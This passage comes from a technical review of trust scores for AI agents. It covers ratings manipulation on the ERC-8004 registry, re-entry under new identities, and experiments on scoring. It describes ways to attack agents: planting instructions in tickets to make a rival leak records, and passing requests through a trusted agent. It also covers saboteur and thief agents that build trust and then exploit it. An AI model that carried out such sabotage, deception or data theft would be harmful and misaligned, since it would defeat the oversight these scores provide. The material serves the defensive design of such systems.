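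The operator can limit the damage by combining all the ratings from a round into one signal. If honest clients submit 15 ratings of 0.95 in the same round as the five zeros, the average is 0.71 and the score falls only to 0.93. An attacker with a thousand identities could still push the average close to 0, but the score would lose at most a tenth of its value per round. If the operator used the median instead of the average, the false ratings would have almost no effect as long as most ratings were honest.

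### What a false rating costs on ERC-8004

Xiong and colleagues measured how cheap such attacks are on ERC-8004, the public registry for AI agents. They collected every registration and piece of feedback on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from the registry's launch in early 2026 to 13 May, along with the transaction fees.

They took an agent's score to be the plain average of its ratings and calculated how many extra ratings of 100 would bring it to 90. For an agent with n ratings averaging m, the answer, rounded up, is

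k = n(90 − m) / (100 − 90)

For the median agent on each blockchain, one rating was enough. Between 68% and 88% of agents, depending on the blockchain, needed five or fewer. Few ratings are needed because most agents have very few to begin with. For example, an agent with two ratings averaging 85 reaches an average of 90 with one more rating of 100.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
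| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Average records per rated agent | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Median cost of one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers with signs of coordination | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

This calculation limits ratings to 100, but the registry accepts values up to 10³⁸, positive or negative. One record can therefore move any plain average to any level. The most-rated agent had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to 0.

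A buyer's software can protect against this by ignoring values outside 0 to 100. Pulling the same agent below 90 would then take 171 ratings of 0, which would cost about 46 cents on Base. Exponential smoothing would protect the agent much less. At λ = 0.9, a single 0 would lower its score from 0.999 to just under 0.9, however many honest ratings came before it.

Honest reviewers can do similar damage by accident, because the registry doesn't set a rating scale. On Ethereum, some reviewers seem to have used the "review" tag for ratings out of 5 and others for ratings out of 100. If an agent has ten ratings of 95 and a satisfied client then gives it 4 out of 5, its average drops from 95 to 87. Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry define a unit and a range for each tag.

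To judge whether manipulation is worthwhile, the researchers compared its cost with the payments that agents on Base had received through x402, a protocol for automatic online payments. The median was $0.70, which is 259 times the cost of one record, and the mean was $16.74. Both figures are rough because the blockchain shows only which wallet received the money, and several agents can share a wallet. The researchers therefore counted a payment only if a single agent held the wallet at the time. They also had to leave out payments that passed through a shared escrow account.

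These omissions make the totals for individual agents too low. But an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as certain other transfers, so some of the money the researchers counted may have been unrelated to the agent's work. The median also covers only agents with at least one payment that the researchers could attribute, and better data could move it either way. Still, even if the true median were a hundredth of the reported one, a false rating would cost less than that. A serious thief would probably ignore an agent that has earned 70 cents and target one of the few with much larger incomes.

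The evidence of actual manipulation comes mainly from tracing where reviewers' wallets got their first money. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets. Each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 never made another transaction. Other cases are less clear, since strangers who withdraw money from the same exchange could also appear to share a funder. Among agents that also had other feedback, the suspicious feedback raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BSC. The study doesn't establish whether anybody lost money as a result.

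### Making a rival break a rule

An attacker can also get a rival to commit a real violation. Suppose an agent answers support tickets, and the attacker uses a ticket to ask for the full account record "for verification". If the agent sends it, the log contains a real leak. With a signal of −0.1 for each leak, five leaks in a row lower the agent's score from 0.95 to 0.52. To keep the average score below 0.8, the attacker has to succeed in just over one round in seven.

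Tricking a rival with planted text is harder than submitting false ratings, because the rival has to read the text and act on it. But it can also make scores misleading. If an attacker targets only one of two agents that are equally easy to trick, their scores will differ widely although they are equally unsafe, and the system will send work to the one that wasn't attacked.

If the monitor is crude, the attacker could ask the rival to repeat a made-up credit card number, and the monitor might record a leak even though the rival leaked nothing.

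When someone tricks an agent with a planted instruction, it would be safer to restrict the agent's access immediately, whoever was to blame, and restore its score only after it resists similar instructions in a supervised test. If evidence of planting in the logs were enough to restore the score, the owner of a dishonest agent could plant an instruction itself, let the agent steal the data, and ask for the score back. Giving every agent the same tests would also make their scores comparable again.

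### When the only correct agent loses trust

Some systems have no independent way to check answers, so they score agents by how well they agree with one another. Suppose five agents check contracts for errors. Four run on the same model and miss the same faulty clause, while the fifth runs on a different model and finds it. Agreement-based scoring gives the four a signal of 1 and the fifth a signal of 0. After five such contracts, the fifth agent's score has dropped from 0.95 to 0.56, as it would after five false ratings, though nobody has lied. If the system also weights answers by trust, the agent's next correct warning will count for less.

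Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, tested a scheme of this kind for their company, DGrid AI. Five small models scored the outputs of language models from 0 to 10, and the system combined the scores of three at a time into a consensus. After each round, it multiplied each evaluator's trust weight by

1 + η(0.5 − d)

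where η (eta) is a learning rate and d is the evaluator's distance from the consensus, divided by 10. An evaluator therefore gains trust whenever its score is within five points of the consensus. That is very lenient. An attacker could take four points off every rival's score and still gain trust each time.

One of the five evaluators gave scores that correlated negatively (−0.49) with the quality of the outputs, which the researchers measured by word overlap with reference answers. It could still have gained trust, because its scores differed from the consensus by only 2.1 points on average, so its weight would tend to rise under the formula. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that weights can drift up to the maximum, which makes the weighted average the same as a plain one. In their attack tests, the two averages gave nearly identical results.

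Without attackers, the median correlated better with quality than the plain average did (0.75 compared with 0.58). But the median needs most evaluators to be honest. When 80% of them deliberately lowered their scores, the models' average reward fell by 57% with the median and 52% with the plain average.

Tian and colleagues suggest occasionally including tasks with more reliable supervision. If the operator scores agents on some tasks with known answers, an agent that is right when the others are wrong gains trust. The operator could also count all agents running on the same model as one vote, because four copies making the same mistake provide little more evidence than one.

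### Borrowed trust

An agent with a score of 0.3 may have no access to the customer database, but it can write a report for an agent that has access and a score of 0.95. If the report contains a request for customer records and the trusted agent carries it out, the system checks only the trusted agent's score.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) includes both parts of this problem among its 193 threats. One agent may accept another's output without checking it, and an attacker may get an agent to carry out privileged operations for a less privileged one. Human approval doesn't always help, because the approval screen may show only the first agent's goal and not the payments or database changes that other agents will make. The researchers used AI to generate the initial list and had an expert review it, so the list covers what could go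 wrong but not how often it does.

A system could label each piece of work with the lowest score of any agent that contributed to it. The request for customer records would then count as coming from an agent at 0.3. This works for short chains, but if each agent has a 10% chance of being below the threshold at any given time, a chain of ten agents would pass only about 35% of the time. Web pages and customer emails have no score. It seems more practical to apply the rule only to dangerous actions and to check whether the agent that first asked for the action had permission.

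The system also needs a rule for whose score to lower after a leak. If only the trusted agent loses trust, the agent that supplied the material can lower the trusted agent's score without losing any trust itself. If only the supplier loses trust, the trusted agent has no incentive to check what it receives. Penalising both seems fairest, but the system can do this only if it records which agent supplied each part of the work.

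### Coming back under a new name

An owner can escape a penalty by replacing the agent's identity, so no penalty can be a bigger burden than that replacement. Copying an AI agent takes almost no effort, and the copy is as skilled as the original. Registering the copy can be just as easy. Xiong and colleagues found single transactions on Ethereum that registered as many as 182 agents, and such batches accounted for nearly half of the 32,343 agents there.

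Hoffman and colleagues note that systems based only on negative feedback are especially vulnerable to owners who come back under a new name, because a newcomer looks as good as a participant with a long, clean record. The penalty ledger for network tools, for instance, starts every tool at 100.

An owner can also benefit from holding several identities at once. With a threshold of 0.7 and λ = 0.9, an owner with ten perfectly rated agents can commit 40 violations in a row, compared with four for an owner with one such agent. Hoffman and colleagues describe groups that take turns, with some members misbehaving while the others rebuild their reputations.

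Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, found that a large degree of cooperation can survive when people can change their names freely online, if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established participants. The dues discourage people from cheating and starting again under a new name. Suppose an agent's owner can gain $20 by cheating, and a new identity costs five cents. If newcomers get full pay and good jobs from the start, the owner can cheat and come back for five cents. To remove the incentive, newcomers have to lose about $20 in pay or opportunities before others treat them as established. If cheating leads to the loss of an identity only half the time, the dues have to be about $40.

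Honest newcomers pay the same dues. An owner who expects to earn only $15 above costs from a short project would stay away. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in their model, no other stable arrangement can sustain significantly more cooperation, so a cleverer scoring formula won't remove this cost. In *Flow-based reputation*, Simone, Škorić and Zannone (2012) require that newcomers neither benefit nor suffer from being new, but a system can't fully achieve this while identities are free. A deposit is easier on honest newcomers than dues, because they eventually get their money back.

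AI agents make the problem worse because an owner can put a hundred copies through probation at once and keep them in reserve. If probation is only a waiting period, the owner waits once and gets a hundred established identities, so the system has to require money or useful work for each one. ERC-8004 identities are also transferable tokens, and feedback is attached to the agent's number rather than its owner, so a dishonest owner could presumably buy an identity with a good record.

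### Deciding which raters to believe

The simplest defence against fake raters is to give more weight to ratings from agents that are themselves well rated. In EigenTrust, an older system that Simone and colleagues describe, each agent passes reputation on to the agents it has rated well, and the operator gives starting reputation to participants it already trusts. Suppose agents pass on 85% of their reputation, and a ring of fake agents rates only its own members. Let M be the ring's total reputation and F the reputation that outsiders direct to it through their ratings. Then

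M = 0.85(M + F)

and so M is about 5.7F. If no outsider rates the ring well, F is 0 and the ring has no reputation, whether it has ten members or ten thousand. This is an excellent defence against mass-produced identities. But a ring that fools a few outsiders can multiply the reputation it gets from them. EigenTrust's values also only rank agents, so they are hard to compare with a fixed threshold. Simone and colleagues designed their own version partly to fix this.

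Both versions assume that agents that do honest work also give honest ratings. In *Globally Decoupled Reputations for Large Distributed Networks* (2007), Swamynathan, Zhao and colleagues reject this assumption because colluders can provide good service to gain the influence they need to slander others. Their system gives each participant separate scores for its service and its ratings. After a transaction, the client compares its experience with earlier ratings of the same provider. Raters gain credibility if their ratings match the client's experience and lose it if they don't.

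In simulations with about 100 computers, this kept errors in the service scores close to zero as long as most participants were honest. Weighting ratings by service record worked well against participants that always misbehaved, but poorly against those that misbehaved only sometimes.

The printed formula needs a correction, however. If F is now a rater's credibility and s is its rating (0 or 1), the service score is

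(s₁F₁ + s₂F₂ + … + sₙFₙ) / n

A rating of 0 adds nothing to the numerator, whatever the rater's credibility, but it still counts in n. If an agent has ten ratings of 1 from fully credible raters and ten ratings of 0 from raters with no credibility, its score is 0.5. Dividing by the sum of the F values instead of n gives the correct score of 1. The researchers' code presumably did something like this, because the simulated errors were very small.

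An operator can do the same in a smoothed score by multiplying the weight of each new rating, 1 − λ, by the rater's credibility. At λ = 0.9, five zeros from raters with a credibility of 0.1 would lower the honest agent's score from 0.95 to 0.90 instead of 0.56. But Swamynathan and colleagues start everyone with a credibility of 1, so a slanderer could regain full influence by returning under a new name. Starting new raters near 0 prevents this, but it also gives honest first-time clients almost no influence.

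Judging raters by agreement can also discredit victims. If an agent serves 95 clients well and cheats five, the five honest complaints contradict most later clients' experience, so the victims lose credibility as raters. An agent that chooses its victims carefully can therefore keep an excellent score and make the complaints against it count for less.

### Requiring proof of payment

A system could count only ratings from clients that have paid for the agent's work. On ERC-8004, this would remove nearly every rating, because at most 0.6% of the records on any of the three blockchains included proof of payment. The other reviewers might have paid without including proof, but on Base only 6.2% had ever made a payment of the kind x402 uses. That figure may overstate how many paid for the agent's work, because Xiong and colleagues couldn't reliably tell whether the payment had gone to the agent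 under review.

This requirement works much better against slander than against false praise. An attacker slandering a rival has to buy something from it for each rating, so five false ratings of an agent that charges $10 cost $50, which the rival keeps. An attacker praising its own agent can pay itself from another wallet and lose only the fees. Weighting ratings by the amount paid doesn't help much, because the attacker can send itself larger sums. Hoffman and colleagues similarly say that proof of transactions in general stops individual cheats but not groups that deal with one another.

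Proof that the agent did the work, such as confirmation from an independent checker, would be stronger evidence than payment. It would make fake jobs more expensive, but colluders could still arrange easy jobs and do them properly. Requiring payment also excludes honest feedback on free services.

### Binding agents to their owners

The most direct defence against re-entry is to tie every agent to a verified person or company and let new agents inherit their owner's record. To return with a clean record, an owner would then need a new company or a stolen identity, which costs far more than a registration fee. The system could also count twenty reviewers with the same owner as one.

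ERC-8004 stops owners from rating their agents from their own addresses, but owners can get around this by using a new wallet. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the combined influence of all wallets with the same source of funds. That would have caught the operator with 80 wallets, but an attacker who knows the rule can fund each wallet from a different source, and the system may wrongly group strangers whose wallets share a source.

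Registration records can also point to the wrong party. An account associated with Nookplot, a platform that registers agents for others, received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. If scores were tied to whoever first registered an agent, thousands of unrelated agents would share one record.

Even when an agent's owner is correctly identified, it is hard to decide how much of the agent's penalty the owner's other agents should share. If one misconfigured agent lowers the scores of a company's other 999, the company has a strong incentive to supervise them all, but clients learn less about each one. If the penalty stays with the one agent, the company can replace it with an unpenalized copy. A reasonable compromise is to share penalties among agents with the same model, instructions and tools, since they are likely to have the same fault. Owner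 checks also can't stop somebody from paying real people to write false reviews under their own names.

Inside a single company, the operator knows who runs each agent, so it can prevent most re-entry by keeping an agent's old score when a developer redeploys it under a new name.

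## Whether trust scores improve the work of AI agents: the tests so far

A trust score can respond to conduct as its designer intended without improving a group of agents' work. To test whether it helps, an experimenter has to compare groups with and without scores, using a measure of success that doesn't include trust.

### Removing the trust scores

In Jamshidi's tests of SGTO-MAS, the 20 agents ran on four language models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1. Half of the 500 queries were attacks that attempted prompt injection, jailbreaks, tool misuse, data leaks or the spread of hallucinations. Jamshidi then removed one part of the system at a time.

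| Version | Decision score | Measured risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.528 | 0.300 |
| Without trust scores | 0.497 (−5.9%) | 0.340 (+13.3%) |
| Without consensus weighting | 0.492 (−6.8%) | 0.360 (+20.0%) |
| Without risk modelling | 0.540 (+2.3%) | 0.420 (+40.0%) |

Trust scores seem to help, but the decision score doesn't measure whether an answer was right. It combines four quantities, with weights ξ (xi):

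decision score = ξ₁ × trust + ξ₂ × agreement + ξ₃ × quality − ξ₄ × risk

Removing trust from the system can therefore lower the decision score even if every answer stays the same. Jamshidi also reports a correlation of 0.982 between trust and the decision score. The formula alone would produce a positive correlation, and a very high one if the other terms barely changed. One of them probably didn't change at all, because Jamshidi held the system's quality indicator at 0.5 in every run.

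In the published results, trust ranged from 0.40 to 0.82 and the decision score from 0.525 to 0.693. If the extremes came from the same runs, the decision score rose by 0.168 while trust rose by 0.42, or exactly 0.4 times as much. Giving trust a weight of 0.4 in the decision score would then explain the whole range, even if the answers never got any better.

Trust also hardly varied. It averaged 0.4058, just above its minimum of 0.4000, so it can have reached 0.5 in at most 29 of the 500 runs. No agent turned bad partway through, which is when a trust score should be most useful. Jamshidi calls the 500 runs independent. If that means the scores didn't carry over from one query to the next, the experiment didn't test trust over time.

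The accuracy figures are better evidence. SGTO-MAS was 84.2% accurate, compared with 84.0% when all 20 agents took part and 74.5% with randomly chosen agents. It took 24 seconds per query, a third less than the 36 seconds needed with every agent. But the system also chose its teams by role, risk and diversity, and Jamshidi gives no accuracy figure for the version without trust scores, so we can't tell how much the scores contributed, if anything.

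### What the rules blocked and what the score added

Pervez, Gaurav and colleagues (2025), in *Governance-as-a-Service*, tested a layer of software that checks each action an agent proposes before it takes effect. Breaking a "coercive" rule gets the action blocked, and breaking a "normative" one brings a warning. "Mimetic" rules describe good practice. From the violations, the software computes a trust factor for each agent:

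trust = w₁(1 − C/N) + w₂(1 − W/N) + w₃(1 − M/N) − w₄S

C, W and M are the numbers of coercive, normative and mimetic violations in N actions. S adds up the severity of past violations, with recent ones counting more. The appendix gives a different formula, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

trust = 1 − (w₁C + w₂W + w₃M + w₄S)/N

The two formulas can give very different results. Suppose a trading agent makes 1,000 clean trades and then breaks a coercive rule with a severity of 0.9. With the weights that Pervez and colleagues recommend for trading (0.9 for coercive violations and 0.6 for severity), the first formula lowers the agent's trust score by about 0.54. The second lowers it by less than 0.002, so a long record almost completely hides a serious violation.

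It is unclear which formula produced the results. In one experiment, agents writing essays had average trust factors of up to 2.275, but the first formula can't exceed 1.7 with the weights recommended for essays, and the second can't exceed 1.

The trading experiment had three regimes: no governance, governance, and governance with deliberately injected rule-breaking trades.

| Regime | Trades blocked | Average trust |
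|---|---|---|
| No governance | None | 0.727 |
| Governance | 33 of 42 | 0.673 |
| Governance and injected violations | 693 of about 710 | 0.639 |

Even when the software blocked nearly 98% of trades, average trust was only 0.09 lower than with no governance, so the trust factor barely reflected the blocking. Fixed rules, such as a ban on putting more than 5% of the portfolio into one position, blocked the trades. This is good evidence that hard limits stop the actions they describe.

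Trust could even weaken those limits. According to the main text, the software blocks every coercive violation, whatever the agent's trust, but a table in the appendix lists only a warning for a highly trusted agent. If the table is right, an agent could earn trust on small trades and then break the position limit on a large one.

Pervez and colleagues also compared their software with other filters. It caught 90% of harmful actions, and 95% of the actions it blocked were harmful. The figures for OpenAI's moderation service were 85% and 89%. They credit the trust history with reducing false alarms, but they didn't test the software without it. In a separate test, 40% of prompt injections got past the rules at first, and 10% did after the researchers patched the rules. Both figures come from the same set of attacks, so the improvement may not carry over to new ones.

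### Spotting a saboteur and still failing to agree

The negotiation experiments in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* use a much better measure of success, whether the agents reach a deal. Five agents negotiate over a series of 20 projects, and one of them has the secret goal of making every negotiation fail. A deal needs four votes out of five, so the saboteur can't block it alone. Every game contains deals that all four honest agents could accept.

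After each game, the agents update their private scores for one another in one of three ways. In the first two, the language model rates each party's conduct and applies exponential smoothing with λ = 0.7, which gives a half-life of about two games. The model follows a rubric in one, with measures such as how often a party's vote blocked a deal, and chooses its own criteria in the other. In the third, the model counts good and bad acts, and ordinary software turns the counts into a Beta score with a forgetting factor of 0.9.

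The table shows how often honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score. The ranges cover agents with and without instructions on how to use the scores.

| Method | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, model's own criteria | 98% | 75–89% |
| Smoothing, rubric | 74–77% | 96–97% |
| Beta score | 90–95% | 90–95% |

This comes close to comparing smoothing with evidence counts on the same agents. The Beta score was the most dependable, but the counting rule may not be the reason, because that version also used different evidence, kept it for longer and had software do the arithmetic. The two smoothed versions can be compared more directly because they used the same formula and the same λ. Gemini's success rate still differed by more than 20 percentage points between them, depending on where the signal came from. Improving the signal may therefore help more than changing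 the update rule.

The scores also varied by method. The saboteur scored about 0.2 under Gemini's own criteria and between 0.42 and 0.51 under the Beta method. A threshold of 0.4 would therefore have excluded it only under Gemini's criteria, although both methods usually ranked it last.

Agents that received scores without instructions never reached significantly more agreements than agents with no scores, even when the scores were accurate. Instructions made a large difference to Grok in games with one hard bargainer, an honest agent that holds out for better terms. Grok's agreement rate in these games was 45.5% with no scores and 68.5% when it received instructions along with either Beta scores or smoothed scores based on its own criteria.

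The researchers checked whether the instructions alone could explain this. With the same instructions but every score fixed at 0.5, the agreement rate was 49.0%. With random scores it was 55.5%, an increase that could be due to chance. So the agents needed both informative scores and advice on using them.

A replay test gave more direct evidence of this. The researchers took the Beta scores that uninstructed Grok agents had formed and gave them to agents with instructions. With the same scores, agreement rose from 35.5% to 66.0%. But in games with two hard bargainers, the replay gains were only 3.5 to 8 points and could have been due to chance.

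A deal survives one rejection, so the saboteur can block it only if an honest agent also votes no. This happened in around 90% of Gemini's failed games with two hard bargainers, and in up to 48% of Grok's. The agents' private reasoning shows that the honest agent usually knew who the saboteur was, but recognised in only 0.8% of cases that its own vote was decisive. Some agents reasoned that their vote didn't matter because the saboteur would reject the deal anyway, although a yes vote would have passed it.

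Recognising a reliable peer seems to be the easier part in other settings too. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most models picked out the most reliable peer from past interactions more than 90% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. A system that applies the scores in software, for instance by weighting votes, would not rely on agents to use them.

Better negotiators may also need trust scores less. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached a deal in 94.5% of games without scores, which left little room for improvement. The main results come from two weaker negotiators and a saboteur that followed fixed instructions.

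### Paying to check a teammate

Agents can also show trust by not checking one another's work. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured this with a game in which four agents must find a four-part password. Each agent knows one part and starts with four coins, and it can pay a coin to check another agent's part. If an agent volunteers the right password, every surviving agent escapes with its remaining coins. A wrong password eliminates the volunteer, and if nobody volunteers in a round, the game eliminates an agent at random.

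Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and Chen scripted the fourth. To separate trust from general caution, Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games.

When the scripted teammate was always right, most models learned to check less. Checks per game fell from 4.9 to 1.3 for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 2.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2.8 to 0.4 for GPT-5.1 and from 2.6 to 0.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 mini changed less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, going from 6.2 to 5.7.

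Checking increased again after failures. When the teammate made two mistakes after three reliable games, Opus averaged 2.5 checks per game instead of 1.3. Models also differed in whom they checked. After a single mistake in the first game, GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at the teammate responsible, up from 7% with no history, while the two Claude models spread their checks much as before. But after two early mistakes in a row, both Claude models directed more than half of their checks at that teammate.

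Trust recovered more slowly than it formed, as it would under an asymmetric rule. But the models also reacted to the pattern of mistakes in a way that smoothing doesn't reproduce. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the culprit when the mistakes came in games 1 and 2, but only 24% when they came in games 1 and 5. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%.

A smoothed score that starts at 1, with λ = 0.9, would end the 11 games at 0.926 when the mistakes were closer together and 0.912 when they were further apart. The second score is slightly lower because one of the mistakes was more recent. Chen suggests that the models remember a kind of story, in which two mistakes in a row make the teammate "unreliable". That could be sensible if clustered mistakes are a sign of a lasting fault. Clustered mistakes may also be easier to detect, since the agents had to infer mistakes from conflicting answers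 and failed passwords.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that never learned to trust, came last in all five scenarios with mistakes. It averaged 0.7 to 1.2 coins per agent per game, against 2.6 to 3.3 for GPT-5.1. The main reason was indecision. Rounds in which nobody volunteered caused 99% of its agents' deaths, and wrong passwords caused only 1%. Constant checking can be dangerous when waiting carries a penalty.

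But this game makes checking unattractive. An agent with four coins that volunteers without checking a doubtful part keeps all four if the part is right and loses them all if it is wrong. Checking first leaves it with three. By this rough calculation, checking is worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake is above 25%, and a teammate that fails once in 11 games is wrong only 9% of the time. If a mistake could leak a customer database, checking would be worthwhile at a much lower risk.

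The link between trust and success is also weaker than the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash suggests. That model did badly even with a perfect teammate, averaging 0.86 coins, so it may simply be worse at the game. GPT-5.4 mini formed only weak trust but earned more than either Claude model when the teammate was reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro formed strong trust and earned almost as much as GPT-5.1 with a perfect teammate, but it dropped to second-last when the teammate failed twice early.

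### How the tests compare

| Study | Update rule | Source of signals | Adaptive adversary | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamshidi | Smoothing, with no value given for λ | Compliance checks and risk estimates | No, adversarial queries only | Decision score that includes trust; risk; accuracy for the full system |
| Pervez and colleagues | Violation rates and recent severity | Written rules | No, injected violations | Actions blocked and average trust |
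| *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* | Smoothing or Beta scores | Agents' assessments of each game | No, saboteur with fixed instructions | Deals reached |
| Chen | None; agents keep a written summary | Conflicting answers and failed passwords | No, scripted teammate | Checks bought and coins kept |

None of these adversaries learned the update rule and planned around it, so the tests provide little evidence about agents that build trust and then exploit it. The simulated market with GPT-4o sellers doesn't provide that evidence either, because ratings there had no effect on sales.

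The tests also do not show which update rule is best. *DynaTrust* does not test a symmetric score, and Nipu and colleagues combine evidence counts, forgetting and a heavier penalty for failures. An experiment would have to vary these three separately to show which of them matters.

### An experiment to separate the four views

A better experiment could have agents handle customer requests using made-up records, each with a hidden marker, so the experimenters could trace every leak, including those the monitor missed. They would assign the work using one of four scores: a smoothed score, an asymmetric score, a Beta score minus two standard deviations, or a random number as a control. They would test each score with and without hard limits and deposits, making eight versions with the same agents, tasks and monitor.

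The experimenters would need to tune the three real scores so that all three wrongly exclude honest agents equally often, as Lucas and Saccucci compared control charts at the same false-alarm rate. Otherwise, a strict threshold could make a poor rule look good.

Most of the agents would be honest and make occasional mistakes. One would switch to a worse model halfway through, another would read planted instructions, and a third would join late with no track record. The last would steal records and earn money for them. It would be given the rule and its own score, and it would get practice runs against each version. Jobs would range in value from $1 to $1,000. The monitor would catch 90% of violations in half of the runs and 30% in the rest.

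Success would be the value of correct work minus the losses from leaks and theft. The work that honest agents lost through wrongful exclusion would be reported separately. If one smoothed number is enough, the other scores should add little. An asymmetric score should do best against planted instructions when the monitor is accurate, and counts of evidence should help mainly with the newcomer. If hard limits matter most, adding them should prevent most of the $1,000 thefts whichever score is used, and changing the score should make much less difference.

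Such an experiment would need about 3,400 runs, or about 430 for each version, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 5% in the share of runs with a major theft. The experimenters could save money by first running recorded signals through each rule on an ordinary computer and dropping settings that do badly. They would still need live runs for the thief, because a recording can't show how the thief would have behaved under a different rule.
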